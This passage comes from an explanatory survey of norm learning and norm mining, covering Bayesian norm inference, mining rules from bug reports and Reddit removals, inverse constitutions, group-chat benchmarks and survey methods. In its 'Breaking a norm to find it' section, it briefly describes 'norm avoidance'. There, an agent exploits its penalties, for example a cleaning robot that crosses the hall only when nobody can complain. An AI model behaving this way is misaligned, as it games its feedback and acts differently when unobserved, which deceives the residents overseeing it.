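Suppose one very active government produces 10% of the sequences, and its policy makes them twice as probable under some candidate norm as under "no norm". Suppose also that each of the other sequences lowers the candidate's log odds by 0.05. The government's sequences add 51,391 × 0.693, or about 35,600, to the log odds, and the others subtract about 23,100. The total of about 12,500 would rank this one government's policy sixth in the table.

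The original records include the names, so an analyst could check for this by leaving out each country in turn. Murali and colleagues suggest that future work look for norms specific to groups of countries.

### A game with individual rewards and shared norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which watched other agents pick apples and clean a river, has a more detailed model of what people want. It is based on a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act repeatedly, their actions change the state of the world, and each agent receives its own rewards. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms that all the agents share, and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. An agent then values an outcome at

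its own reward − the expected cost of the norms it breaks

In the experiments, an apple was worth 1, any action cost 0.01, and breaking a prohibition cost 1.

The learner uses Bayes' theorem to estimate which set of norms N the others follow:

P(N | actions) ∝ P(actions | N) × P(N)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To find P(actions | N), it works out how valuable each action would be to an agent that knew and followed N. It assumes that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the value of the action, including later rewards. Agents therefore usually choose better actions, but not always.

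With 68 candidate norms, there are 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) possible sets, far too many to check. The learner instead uses a mean-field approximation, updating each norm separately as if it were the only one. This makes the calculation feasible, but the learner can't reject a norm on the grounds that another norm already explains the same behaviour, which is probably why it accepted so many near-duplicates. The GDELT study has the same weakness.

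Each candidate norm began with a probability of 5%, and the learner accepted it once that probability reached 95%. As the learner observed behaviour for longer, it found more of the real norms, but a smaller share of the norms it accepted were real.

| Real norms | Precision and recall after 75 steps | Precision and recall after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% and 9% | 6% and 57% |
| 3 | 24% and 37% | 18% and 83% |
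| 5 | 47% and 25% | 32% and 83% |

The learner was still faster than methods that learn by trial and error without a model of the world, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say need millions of steps. But it accepted roughly nine or ten norms per run when only one was real, so an assistant that told a guest about all of them would mostly be wrong.

### When one member follows a private rule

The learner assumes that everyone follows the same norms and that everyone else already knows them. Under these assumptions, it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes, and it treats any behaviour that self-interest can't explain as evidence of a shared norm.

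The formal definition includes this assumption. A norm holds in the game if compliance, averaged over all agents and all steps, is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted rate of violations. With ε = 0.2, the shoe rule would count as a norm in both the lax house and the divided house. The definition does not require agents to expect compliance from each other.

Suppose one of the three experienced agents has a private rule never to take the last apple in a patch. In the immediate choice alone, eating the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0. A norm against eating it would reduce the value of eating to 0.

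| Choice | Probability without the norm | Probability with the norm | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the apple | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| Leave the apple | 0.27 | 0.50 | +0.62 |

To go from a probability of 5% to 95%, the log odds have to rise by about 5.9. What happens next depends on the other two agents:

- **They never come across a last apple.** The learner accepts the norm after the first agent has left ten apples.
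- **They come across one as often as the first agent and always eat it.** Each round of three choices changes the log odds by 0.62 − 0.38 − 0.38 = −0.14, so the learner gradually rejects the norm.
- They come across one as often, but leave it 27% of the time for no particular reason, as the learner's model predicts. The log odds then rise by about 0.40 per round on average, and the learner accepts the norm after about 15 rounds.

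In this example, the log odds rise in the long run whenever agents leave more than 38% of the apples. If four out of ten agents shared the private rule and the other six always ate, the learner would eventually accept a group norm that most agents never followed, and would become more confident in it with more observation.

The mistake can also spread. The learner follows the norms it accepts, so the next newcomer would see two agents leaving the last apple. In another of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, three learners started with no established norms and still came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. In an experiment where new agents replaced old ones, a prohibition survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. In the same way, a private rule could plausibly outlast the agent that started it. By then, every agent might believe the rule was shared, and the belief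 would have become largely true.

The model allows norms for particular roles, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. A designer could likewise write a rule that applies only to Ana. But because the learner scores each norm separately, Ana's behaviour would raise the scores of both the rule for her alone and the rule for everyone. The learner would need to compare the two rules directly.

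Narrower rules also leave less evidence for each rule. The experiment with successive generations had only two agents in each role, so a new agent had one other agent in that role to learn from. Role obligations did not reliably persist, even when agents lived for 600 steps.

### Later learners and language models

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted this approach to a vertigo clinic, using records of ten neurologists from 2016 to 2020. They wanted to stop agents from learning pointless norms, which they suggest can arise when groups of agents reinforce one another's behaviour, as in an echo chamber. Their agents therefore try out norms in a simulation of the clinic and adjust their beliefs according to the results. Li and colleagues also smooth the updates so that beliefs don't jump.

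In each experiment, the agents considered two real protocols and six invented norms. One protocol required doctors to use the three most common diagnostic tests, and the other required certain doctors to attend regular teaching sessions. The agents learned both protocols without becoming confident in any of the invented norms. However, the simulation rewarded agents for following the protocols and penalised violations, and an observer in a shared house would rarely get such clear feedback.

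Li and colleagues treat doctors' tendencies separately from rules about what doctors ought to do. They allow tendencies to differ between doctors by dividing the ten neurologists into five clusters, but they keep the assumption that everyone shares the same norms. A doctor's private rule could therefore still be mistaken for a clinic protocol.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner gave all 68 candidate norms the same initial probability, including a rule against moving while facing east. They suggest that a language model could supply more realistic starting probabilities, or judge whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language. They did not test either idea.

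In the apple example, lowering a norm's initial probability from 5% to 0.01% would raise the number of untouched apples needed to accept it from 10 to 20. That would help screen out strange rules, but it would do less to separate personal norms from group norms, because the personal norms that many people share tend to be sensible. A language model would probably rate "take your shoes off in the hall" as a very plausible house rule, but eight people could just as plausibly have learned the habit from their parents.

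## Mining norms from documents and conversation

A single group chat message, such as "Please smoke in the garden", can reveal a rule that nobody has broken. Members may state rules outright in text, along with exceptions and objections.

An event log records what people did, and a program has to work out whether a norm explains it. With text, the program first has to find the statements that express a norm, then identify whom the norm binds, under what condition, and who is speaking. The speaker matters because a message about shoes from Ben is evidence of what Ben wants, much like one of his complaints.

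### Finding rules by their wording

The older approach looks for words such as "must" and "may not", parses the sentence into its grammatical parts, and uses a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples) to decide what kind of norm it expresses. Contracts state duties in set phrases and name the parties, so a parser can recover the person bound, the forbidden act and the exception from a sentence such as "The tenant must not sublet the room without the landlord's consent". Lawyers and computer scientists often also want to turn the sentence into a formula that a program can reason with. *NLP techniques for normative mining* (2021) reviews the parsing methods for doing this with legal norms.

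Informal writing is harder. In 2016, Avery, Dam and colleagues, in *Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms*, described Norms Miner, a tool for bug reports, in which users and developers describe faults in a program or ask for new features. It assumes that each report contains at most one norm and works in five steps:

1. It splits the report into sentences and labels each word's part of speech.
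2. It scores every sentence and keeps the best. A sentence scores higher if it resembles the report's title, comes early, or contains a word such as "should". It scores lower if it contains code or explains how to reproduce the fault.
3. It marks features of the chosen sentence, such as its tense, negation, strong expectation ("must") and faults ("crashed").
4. A classifier uses these features to choose between four classes: a breach of an existing obligation, a breach of an existing prohibition, a proposed obligation and a proposed prohibition.
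5. A parser extracts the subject, verb phrase and object, plus any condition.

One report concerned Apache Ant, a tool that builds programs from their source code. The method took a sentence from this report and extracted the obligation that "ant should regenerate new copies" if a certain file has changed.

Avery and colleagues developed the method on reports about Ant and also tried it on Eclipse, a programming environment. Two people from outside the project decided which sentences contained norms.

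| Stage | Ant: precision and recall | Eclipse: precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right sentence | 83% and 83% | 45% and 45% |
| Classifying the norm | 73% and 74% | 41% and 44% |
| Extracting the complete norm | 76% and 15% | 90% and 14% |

The paper's main results, a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.73, are only for the classification stage on Ant. The complete tool recovered 25 of Ant's 162 norms. Avery and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the parser, which was trained on newspaper articles and handled jargon and broken grammar poorly. For comparison, they cite a 2014 method by Gao and Singh that classified 868 sentences from business contracts, which are much tidier text, with a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.75.

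Nearly all the norms the tool found were about how the software should behave, not the conduct of the people discussing it. Bug reports rarely mention how members should treat one another, but the tool did find norms between people in a preliminary trial on a mailing list.

Separating existing norms from proposed ones was a useful idea, but a sentence's wording alone doesn't determine which kind it expresses. The tool classed the sentence about new copies as a breach of an existing obligation, but classed a sentence saying that part of Ant "should quote the file names correctly" as a proposal. It also classed one user's remark that a feature "would be nice" as a proposed obligation.

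### One forum thread, three readings

Suppose Carla quotes a 600-word post in full on a gardening forum just to add "I agree". Dev replies, "People should not quote whole posts." A program that searches for "should not" would extract a prohibition that applies to everyone on the forum, but Dev may mean any of three things.

| Reading | What Dev means | A reply that would fit | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
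| His own view | He objects to long quotations, whatever others think | "That's just you" | A personal norm held by Dev |
| A report of the group's rule | Members already expect one another to trim quotations | "Sorry, I forgot" | A candidate group norm, with Dev as one source |
| A proposal | The forum ought to adopt a rule | "I'd support that" | A proposal, and no norm yet |

Now suppose Ed adds to the thread that he likes full quotations because he reads on his phone. Farah writes, "We usually trim quotes here." Dev answers, "Then let's put it in the rules."

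Farah's "we" and "here" suggest a report about the group, but "usually" might describe only a regularity. Dev's "then" suggests he is learning about the practice from her, so his first message was probably his own view. In his second, he proposes writing a rule down. The thread therefore supports a personal norm for Dev and a weak candidate norm for the forum, with Ed as a known dissenter. An apology from Carla would considerably strengthen the case for the forum norm.

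Norms Miner could in principle have recognised Dev's proposal, but it has no class that separates a writer's own view from a report of the group's rule. A program that makes this distinction has to store who made the statement and which of the two it was taken to be, alongside the four parts of the norm.

Frequent posters distort a count of sentences, just as frequent complainants distort a count of complaints. Suppose Dev wrote 45 of the archive's 60 sentences about long quotations, all against them, and 15 other members wrote one each, five against and ten in favour. Then 50 of the 60 sentences (83%) are against long quotations, but only six of the 16 authors (38%) are. Counting authors still leaves out members who never post about the subject.

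Quotation can also lead a program to attribute words to the wrong person. If Ed quotes Dev's message to disagree with it, the archive contains the message twice, the second time in a post by Ed. The program should remove quoted text before it counts anything.

### Norms at several levels on Reddit

Forums also record sanctions, such as a moderator removing a comment. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) looked for norms on Reddit by collecting about 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 of its large communities, called subreddits, between May 2016 and March 2017.

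A comment's removal from one subreddit doesn't show whether the norm it broke is specific to that subreddit or shared by nearly all of them. The researchers therefore estimated whether each of the other subreddits would have removed the same comment.

1. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that its moderators had left up.
2. They ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment, whichever subreddit it came from. Each classifier predicted whether its own subreddit's moderators would have removed it.
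3. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to make the same predictions. This produced six clusters, of between three and 43 subreddits, and four subreddits that stood alone.
4. For each level, they selected the comments that best represented it, as the table shows.
5. A topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, sorted the selected comments into topics. Three people read ten comments from each topic and named the norm that those comments broke.

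| Level | How they selected comments | Norms | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site-wide ("macro") | At least 96 of the 100 classifiers predict removal | 8 | Racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks |
| Shared by some subreddits ("meso") | Top 1% by predicted removal inside the cluster relative to outside it | 21 | Personal anecdotes, links to promotional spam |
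| Local ("micro") | The same ratio, for a subreddit that stands alone | 15 | High-school science theories on r/askscience |

The levels are based on predictions because no comment was posted in all 100 subreddits. The classifiers were moderately accurate, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 71.4%, so requiring 96 of them to agree is a strict test. If all 100 subreddits forbade something, and each classifier independently recognised 90% of breaches, at least 96 would agree on only about 2% of breaches. The site-wide list therefore probably over-represents breaches with unmistakable wording, such as slurs, and may omit norms whose breaches are harder to recognise.

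The levels also overlap. A norm against comments that only say thank you appears in two clusters and also as a local norm of r/AskReddit and r/askscience. One of the eight site-wide norms is against opposing views about Donald Trump, but moderators remove support for him in some subreddits and criticism in others. Two communities can therefore have opposite rules that count as one norm at a higher level.

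It is also unclear how far these are the members' norms. Another site-wide norm forbids abusing or criticising moderators, who are also the people enforcing it. The dataset doesn't record why each comment was removed or whether a person or an automatic filter removed it. One strict moderator's personal norm could therefore look like a local norm, as Ben's complaints could look like a house rule. The three readers could not identify any norm for 32 of the 100 topics, partly because they were outsiders and saw the comments without the surrounding conversation. A follow-up, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), labelled over 40,000 of the removed comments with the site-wide norm each one broke.

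Written rules would not have given the same results. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, studied the rules of 100,000 subreddits and found that the rules depend on local context but share some features across the site. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that about half of all subreddits have no written rules, and that moderators widely enforce norms that are not listed on any rules page.

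*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that the phrases "thinking about starting" and "should I use" strongly predicted comment removal in r/fantasyfootball. Users typically write them when asking about their own fantasy teams. General rules about civility or low-quality comments wouldn't lead anyone to expect these removals, but a classifier trained on moderators' decisions learned the pattern. A search for "should" would also have found the comments containing "should I use", and could have misclassified a breach as a statement of a norm.

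Votes provide evidence of norms from ordinary members. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), three people compared high- and low-scoring comments on 50 posts from five subreddits. Each listed the norms that might explain the scores, and the three then agreed on a final list. Votes reflect the views of more people than a moderator's decision does, but a low score may also mean that readers disagreed with the comment.

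### Turning judgements into written principles

Language models can propose such explanations automatically. Constitutional AI is a method of training a model with feedback based on a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with pairs of texts and a record of which one somebody preferred, and look for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices. Formally, they look for the constitution c that maximises

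agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p₀ stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices of a language model M that follows c.

1. A language model reads each pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle, chosen at random, from each group.
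4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the original choice.
5. The program discards principles that don't help or that seldom apply, and ranks the rest by correct matches minus incorrect ones.

The method can produce a constitution for one person. Findeis and colleagues generated three principles for each of two users of a public chatbot-comparison site who had different preferences, using nine recorded choices from one and 12 from the other. Each constitution helped to reproduce the choices of the user it was made for but worked poorly for the other user's.

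That result is encouraging for telling individuals apart, but the dataset was too small to test the constitutions on new choices. With so few choices, some principles will fit by luck. If 50 irrelevant principles each had a 50% chance of matching each choice, independently, the probability that at least one would match eight or more of nine choices would be about 63%.

To study groups, they used PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries. People born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually highly, and the constitution derived from 30 of their choices suggested that they liked concise answers. But Mistral-7b had won all 30 comparisons, so any typical feature of its answers might have explained the choices. The method also pools the group's choices, so if one person had made 20 of the 30, the constitution could mainly describe her taste.

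Findeis and colleagues stress that several constitutions may fit equally well and that none shows why people chose as they did. A principle can fit even if nobody consciously follows it. For example, "select the response that is overly lengthy" matched 57% to 58% of the relevant choices in two large datasets. Even a correct principle might describe only a preference, because someone can like short answers without expecting others to write them.

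### Norms that a model already knows

A language model learns many norms during training, and it may apply or report these instead of the norms of the group it is observing. Some projects use this knowledge deliberately. *NormGenesis* (2025) used a language model to generate Korean conversational norms from answers to the World Values Survey, then used a model to adapt an earlier list of English and Chinese norms to match. Native speakers or cultural experts checked the results. The resulting 120 norms per language may be plausible for a country, but they aren't evidence about a particular house or forum.

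Findeis and colleagues show how strongly a model's defaults can affect its judgement. They reversed a set of ordinary human preferences, so that the worse answer always won, and generated constitutions from the reversed data. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices by default and with 66% when it followed a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance. A weak model may therefore fail to apply an unusual norm even when it is written down.

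*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether newer models could pick up a local norm from a group chat. In one example, a group of friends answers bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. The model reads 20 to 34 messages, two or three of which demonstrate the hidden norm, and then writes the next message. The study tested eight models on 38 synthetic scenarios, and a model passed a scenario if at least two of its three replies followed the norm.

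The researchers designed the scenarios to separate local norms from default behaviour. They gave a baseline model each scenario's final message without the demonstrations and rejected the scenario if the model's reply already followed the norm.

| Model | No hint | Told that a local pattern or norm may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
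| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Average of all eight | 33.2% | 46.1% |

Without the hint, models often gave generically polite replies. The two large improvements suggest that some models can recognise a local norm but don't apply it in their own replies unless prompted. In a separate trial, prompting models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the responses to them could bring scores close to the maximum.

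The scores may be somewhat too low. A Gemini model judged the replies, and when a person checked 100 of them, the two disagreed on 15. In 12 of those, the model had rejected a reply that the person accepted. The same model was also the baseline for choosing scenarios, which makes Gemini's own result less certain, although a second judge from another company gave similar overall results.

Every scenario contains a norm, so the test can't show how often a model would invent one after receiving the hint. The same group-chat format could include reactions to a model's mistakes. Another benchmark, *SCENE* (2026), requires six models to infer a hidden norm from such reactions.

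An analyst can apply the no-demonstrations comparison to a real archive. Suppose a language model is given the house's group chat and reports a shoe rule. The analyst deletes every message about shoes and runs the model again. If it still reports the rule, it is probably relying on its training data about houses in general, and its first answer was weak evidence about this house.

### Copying one member's habits

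A model that pays attention to the group runs the opposite risk, that of copying everything its members do. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reading the Room*, using norms that were unlikely to appear in training data, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". They contrast their approach with methods that observe from the outside and treat norms as stable. They include among these NormSage, a 2023 system for discovering norms in conversations across languages and cultures.

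In their experiments, a newcomer and two established agents, all language models, answer difficult exam questions. The established agents share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message follows their hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." This gives the newcomer a reason to learn the norm, but the established agents never explain what it did wrong.

The newcomer could not learn the norms just by remembering the last ten debates, even with a leading model. It did much better when a separate component compared messages, looked for a norm and edited the newcomer's draft, though success varied widely with the type of norm.

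The researchers then gave individual established agents habits of their own, which had no effect on whether those agents answered the newcomer. In one example, the norm was to include a particular symbol, while individual agents also used a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The component's written description of the norm required all four. In general, the better a model followed the real norm, the more it copied the habits, and many models copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

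Adding a downside to copying the habits did not help either. Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and introduced habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. According to developmental research they cite, young children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The models kept copying and often ran out of room for the norm or the answer. For Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half.

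A group with two established members is hard for a method that counts messages, because one agent's constant habit appears in half of the group's messages. In a group of ten who write equally often, it would appear in a tenth. Recording who wrote each message would help even in the small group, since both agents follow the norm and only one has any given habit.

These habits resemble Ana's rule for herself, because the agents don't demand them of anyone else. An agent like Ben, who refused to answer anyone who didn't copy his habit, would be harder to distinguish from one enforcing the group's norm. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should consider whether the group would still have sanctioned a message without a particular behaviour. In their setting, a newcomer could test this by omitting the triangle once and seeing who still answers.

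## Asking members and testing candidate norms

The newcomer in the restaurant found two possible tipping rules by mining, one for customers who have paid and one for customers who have eaten and paid. Both fit 100% of the relevant episodes, and both would also fit more meals of the same kind. The newcomer can choose between them by querying, which means asking members of the group questions.

### Asking a neighbour

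In Savarimuthu and colleagues' design, the newcomer starts with the candidate norm that fits the most episodes and asks a neighbour whether it is a norm of the society. If the neighbour says yes, the newcomer stores it as a norm; otherwise, the candidate goes to the bottom of the list. The newcomer then asks about the next candidate, even after a "yes", because several norms may hold at once. In the simulation, agents found the tipping norm faster when they asked more neighbours.

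Savarimuthu and colleagues give two reasons for a newcomer to mine its observations for candidate norms before asking members about them. The first is that a society may have many norms, most of them irrelevant to someone who has come for a meal, whereas an agent that has just seen a waiter yell can ask specifically about tipping. The second is that a neighbour may lie, and a newcomer with no evidence of its own could not tell. Mining first limits its questions to rules that fit what it has seen, though they acknowledge that the neighbour can still lie about one of those. For future work, they suggest asking many neighbours or breaking the candidate norm to see whether a sanction follows.

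Experiments with people also support asking specific questions. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) showed 100 people photographs of everyday scenes and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, forbidden or supposed to do there. Only 32% of those listing permitted actions for a library mentioned using computers. In a further experiment, 360 people judged specific actions one at a time and accepted the seven most commonly listed library actions 99% of the time. People evidently know many norms that they don't think of when asked an open question.

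Asking several neighbours helps if they make mistakes independently. If each has a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer, the majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. But in the simulation, every agent learns norms in the same way, partly by asking others. If all five neighbours relied on the same mistaken agent, asking them would be no more informative than asking that agent.

Asking about each candidate rule in turn may also fail to distinguish them. If both rules describe what paying customers must do here, a neighbour could truthfully say yes to both. The newcomer would learn more by asking whether a customer who buys a takeaway must tip, because only one of the rules requires it.

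### Whose view the question is about

The own-view question, "Do you think people should take their shoes off in the hall?", measures a personal norm. The group question, "Do most others here think people should?", measures an expectation about the group. Suppose the home assistant asks five of the ten residents both questions.

| Resident | Own-view question | Group question |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes |
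| Gita | Yes | No |
| Hugo | Yes | No |
| Iris | Yes | No |
| Jonas | No | No |

Four of the five hold the rule as a personal norm, but only Ben believes that the others expect it of him. Bicchieri's definition requires enough people to have that normative expectation, and one in five is unlikely to be enough, so the shoe rule is not yet a group norm.

Taking one's shoes off could soon become a group norm, because everyone who answered "no" to the group question is wrong about the other four residents. Three of the four people Gita was judging think people should take their shoes off, as do all four people Jonas was judging. If the assistant announced the results, the residents might begin to expect compliance from one another, and the assistant would have helped create the norm it was trying to detect. It should therefore finish asking before it reports anything.

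With more residents, the two questions together separate four situations:

| Most say they think one should | Most say the others think one should | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A group norm that members also support privately |
| Yes | No | A common personal norm |
| No | Yes | A group norm that few members support privately |
| No | No | Neither |

Neither question would reveal Ana's rule for herself, because she would probably answer "no" to the own-view question. The assistant would need to ask whether she would take her own shoes off whatever the others did. To cover Bicchieri's empirical expectations, it would also need to ask how many housemates she thinks comply.

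Smaller changes in wording may matter less. Sarathy and colleagues used two versions of each question, such as "Are you allowed to do this here?" and "Are you permitted to do this here?", and found no difference in results. However, neither version specifies whether the answer should reflect the speaker's own view or everyone's.

### Paying people to predict the common answer

People may answer the group question carelessly or give their own opinion. Krupka and Weber addressed this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) by paying people to predict one another's ratings. Their 199 raters, recruited through three American universities, read about a situation and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The experimenters then picked an action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10, depending on the location,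 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session.

Someone who sees nothing wrong with an action but expects the others to condemn it therefore earns more on average by rating it inappropriate. The scale had no neutral option, because raters might have matched one another by choosing the middle without thinking about norms. Bašić and Verrina's paid ratings of society's opinion work the same way.

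Krupka and Weber tested the method on two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, one player starts with $10 and can give any of it to the other. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and one of them can give money to the other or take it. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but the average ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed.

| Final amounts | Standard version | Bully version |
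|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | Giving nothing: −0.80 | Taking $5: −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | Giving $2: −0.44 | Taking $3: −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Giving $4: 0.14 | Taking $1: −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Giving $5: 0.87 | Taking nothing: 0.93 |

In the bully version, a player who takes even $1 loses much of the approval that comes with an equal split. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more players would split the money equally in that version, and that a larger share of those who kept more than half would keep everything. They then had 106 different students make the choice with real money. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version. Of those who kept more than half, 40% kept everything in the standard version and 52% in the bully version.

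They also fitted a choice model like Bašić and Verrina's, but without personal norms:

utility = 0.656 × dollars kept + 1.858 × appropriateness rating

The rating scale has a range of 2, so players would give up 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or about $5.66, to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. Some of this may be due to personal norms, since the model has no separate term for them.

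Ratings from one set of people predicted what others did, which is useful for norm mining. The raters' own interests may also matter little. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a study also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that the norms were stable across all three.

The payment rewards correct predictions of what others will say, which can differ from what they think. If everyone wrongly believes that the others disapprove of something, they will all rate it inappropriate and earn the bonus. The ratings would then show a norm that nobody privately supports. That may correctly describe the group norm, but it would be a poor guide to personal norms. In a shared house, the residents could also agree on their ratings beforehand.

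### How people misjudge one another

Neighbours can misjudge one another's views on important subjects. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a study of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men took part in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national online survey of about 1,500 married men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the level of agreement.

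The men might have been telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues questioned half of the national sample using a method that hides individual answers. Some of these men received a list of controversial policy statements, and others received the same list with the statement about women's work added. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with. The difference between the two average counts showed that 80% supported women working outside the home, very close to the share who said so when asked directly. This method needs a large sample, so it wouldn't work in a house of ten.

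Not discussing the subject seems to sustain the error. In another national survey, men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives had only small misperceptions, while those who rarely did had very large ones. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns for questions about the effect on family life. Researchers therefore can't assume that people misjudge related opinions in the same way.

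Correcting the error changed behaviour. After the Riyadh survey, a random half of the men were told how many in their session had agreed. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were not told, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were told. Three to five months later, 6% of the men who were not told had wives who had applied for a job outside the home, and the share was 10 percentage points higher among those who were told. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs.

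These results show the risk of inferring private views from behaviour. In the national sample, only 4% of the men had a wife working outside the home. A program that inferred the husbands' views from this would conclude that nearly all of them opposed women working outside the home, although 82% said women should be allowed to do it. The response to the correction shows that mistaken beliefs about other men accounted for some of this gap, but much of it may have other causes, such as the jobs available or what the women wanted.

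Recording names would not solve this, because most of the men's records would be misleading in the same way. A program that estimated each man's views separately would attribute to most of them a personal norm they didn't hold. If it inferred a group norm against women working outside the home, that norm might describe the men's expectations quite well. The program would be wrong only if it also claimed that most of the men agreed with the norm.

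### Breaking a norm to find it

Agents can also learn norms by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and gradually avoids those that lead to penalties. Alcaraz says that such methods work well in complex environments but don't guarantee what the agent learns. He also studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent finds ways around the norms, much as it might exploit a badly designed reward. For example, a cleaning robot penalised for each complaint about its dirty wheels in the hall might learn to cross when nobody is there to complain.

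Testing a norm by breaking it takes the most breaches when the norm is weakly enforced. Suppose a robot vacuums at 10 p.m. to find out whether the house has a rule about quiet evenings. If the rule exists, each breach has a 25% chance of drawing a complaint, and if it doesn't, nobody complains. The chance that a real rule produces no complaint in n breaches is 0.75ⁿ, which first falls below 5% after 11 noisy evenings. If each breach had a 90% chance of drawing a complaint, two evenings would be enough.

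A complaint also wouldn't show whether the norm was personal or shared, because it might come from Ben. To find out, the robot would have to vacuum again on evenings when he was out, causing more breaches. Residents may tolerate noise from a machine that they would not accept from a housemate, so the robot could miss a rule that applies to people.

### Choosing the most informative question

Questions cost people time, and an assistant that asks too many will annoy them. Suppose it has narrowed the shoe rule down to four equally probable possibilities:

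- A: everyone must take their shoes off, including guests.
- B: only residents must.
- C: everyone must, but only in wet weather.
- D: there is no house rule.

A yes-or-no question is most informative when both answers are equally likely. If p is the probability of a "yes", and people answer correctly, the expected information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when p = 0.5.

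| Question | "Yes" if | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Does the house have a shoe rule? | A, B or C | 0.81 bits |
| Must residents take their shoes off on a dry day? | A or B | 1 bit |
| Must guests take their shoes off on a dry day? | A | 0.81 bits |

If the assistant starts by asking about residents on a dry day, it always needs one more question. It asks about guests after a "yes" and about wet weather after a "no". If it starts with the more obvious question of whether there is a rule, it may need three.

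The most informative question isn't always the most useful. If a guest is at the door on a dry day, the assistant only needs to know whether guests must take their shoes off. The answer might leave B, C and D possible, but all three would lead to the same behaviour.

The assistant should not rely on the own-view question to tell a group norm from a common personal norm, because most people would answer "yes" in both cases. Suppose 90% of residents would answer "yes" to the group question if there were a house rule, and 30% would if they merely shared a personal norm. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of a house rule by 3, and each "no" divides them by 7. The five residents gave one "yes" and four "no"s, which divide the odds by about 800 if the answers are independent. Observing 11 noisy evenings without a complaint would divide the odds of a rule about quiet evenings by only about 24.

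### Combining answers that conflict

When members disagree, some of them may be mistaken, or they may have different situations in mind. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, presents a method that keeps the evidence for each context separate. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty with an interval instead of a single probability. The lower end is the support for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. In the paper's library example, the obligation to be quiet has an interval of 0.9 to 1, and a ban on talking has one of 0.3 to 0.6.

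If nobody has answered yet, the interval is 0 to 1. Each new answer then changes both ends:

new end = p₁ × old end + p₂ × the same end for the new answer

where p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and set the weight of old and new evidence. In the simplest case, both ends are 1 for a clear "yes" and 0 for a clear "no". If p₂ is always the same, recent answers count for more than early ones. The order stops mattering if the nth answer has a weight of 1/(n + 1), which gives these results:

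| Answers | Interval |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| 2 yes, 2 no | 0.40 to 0.60 |
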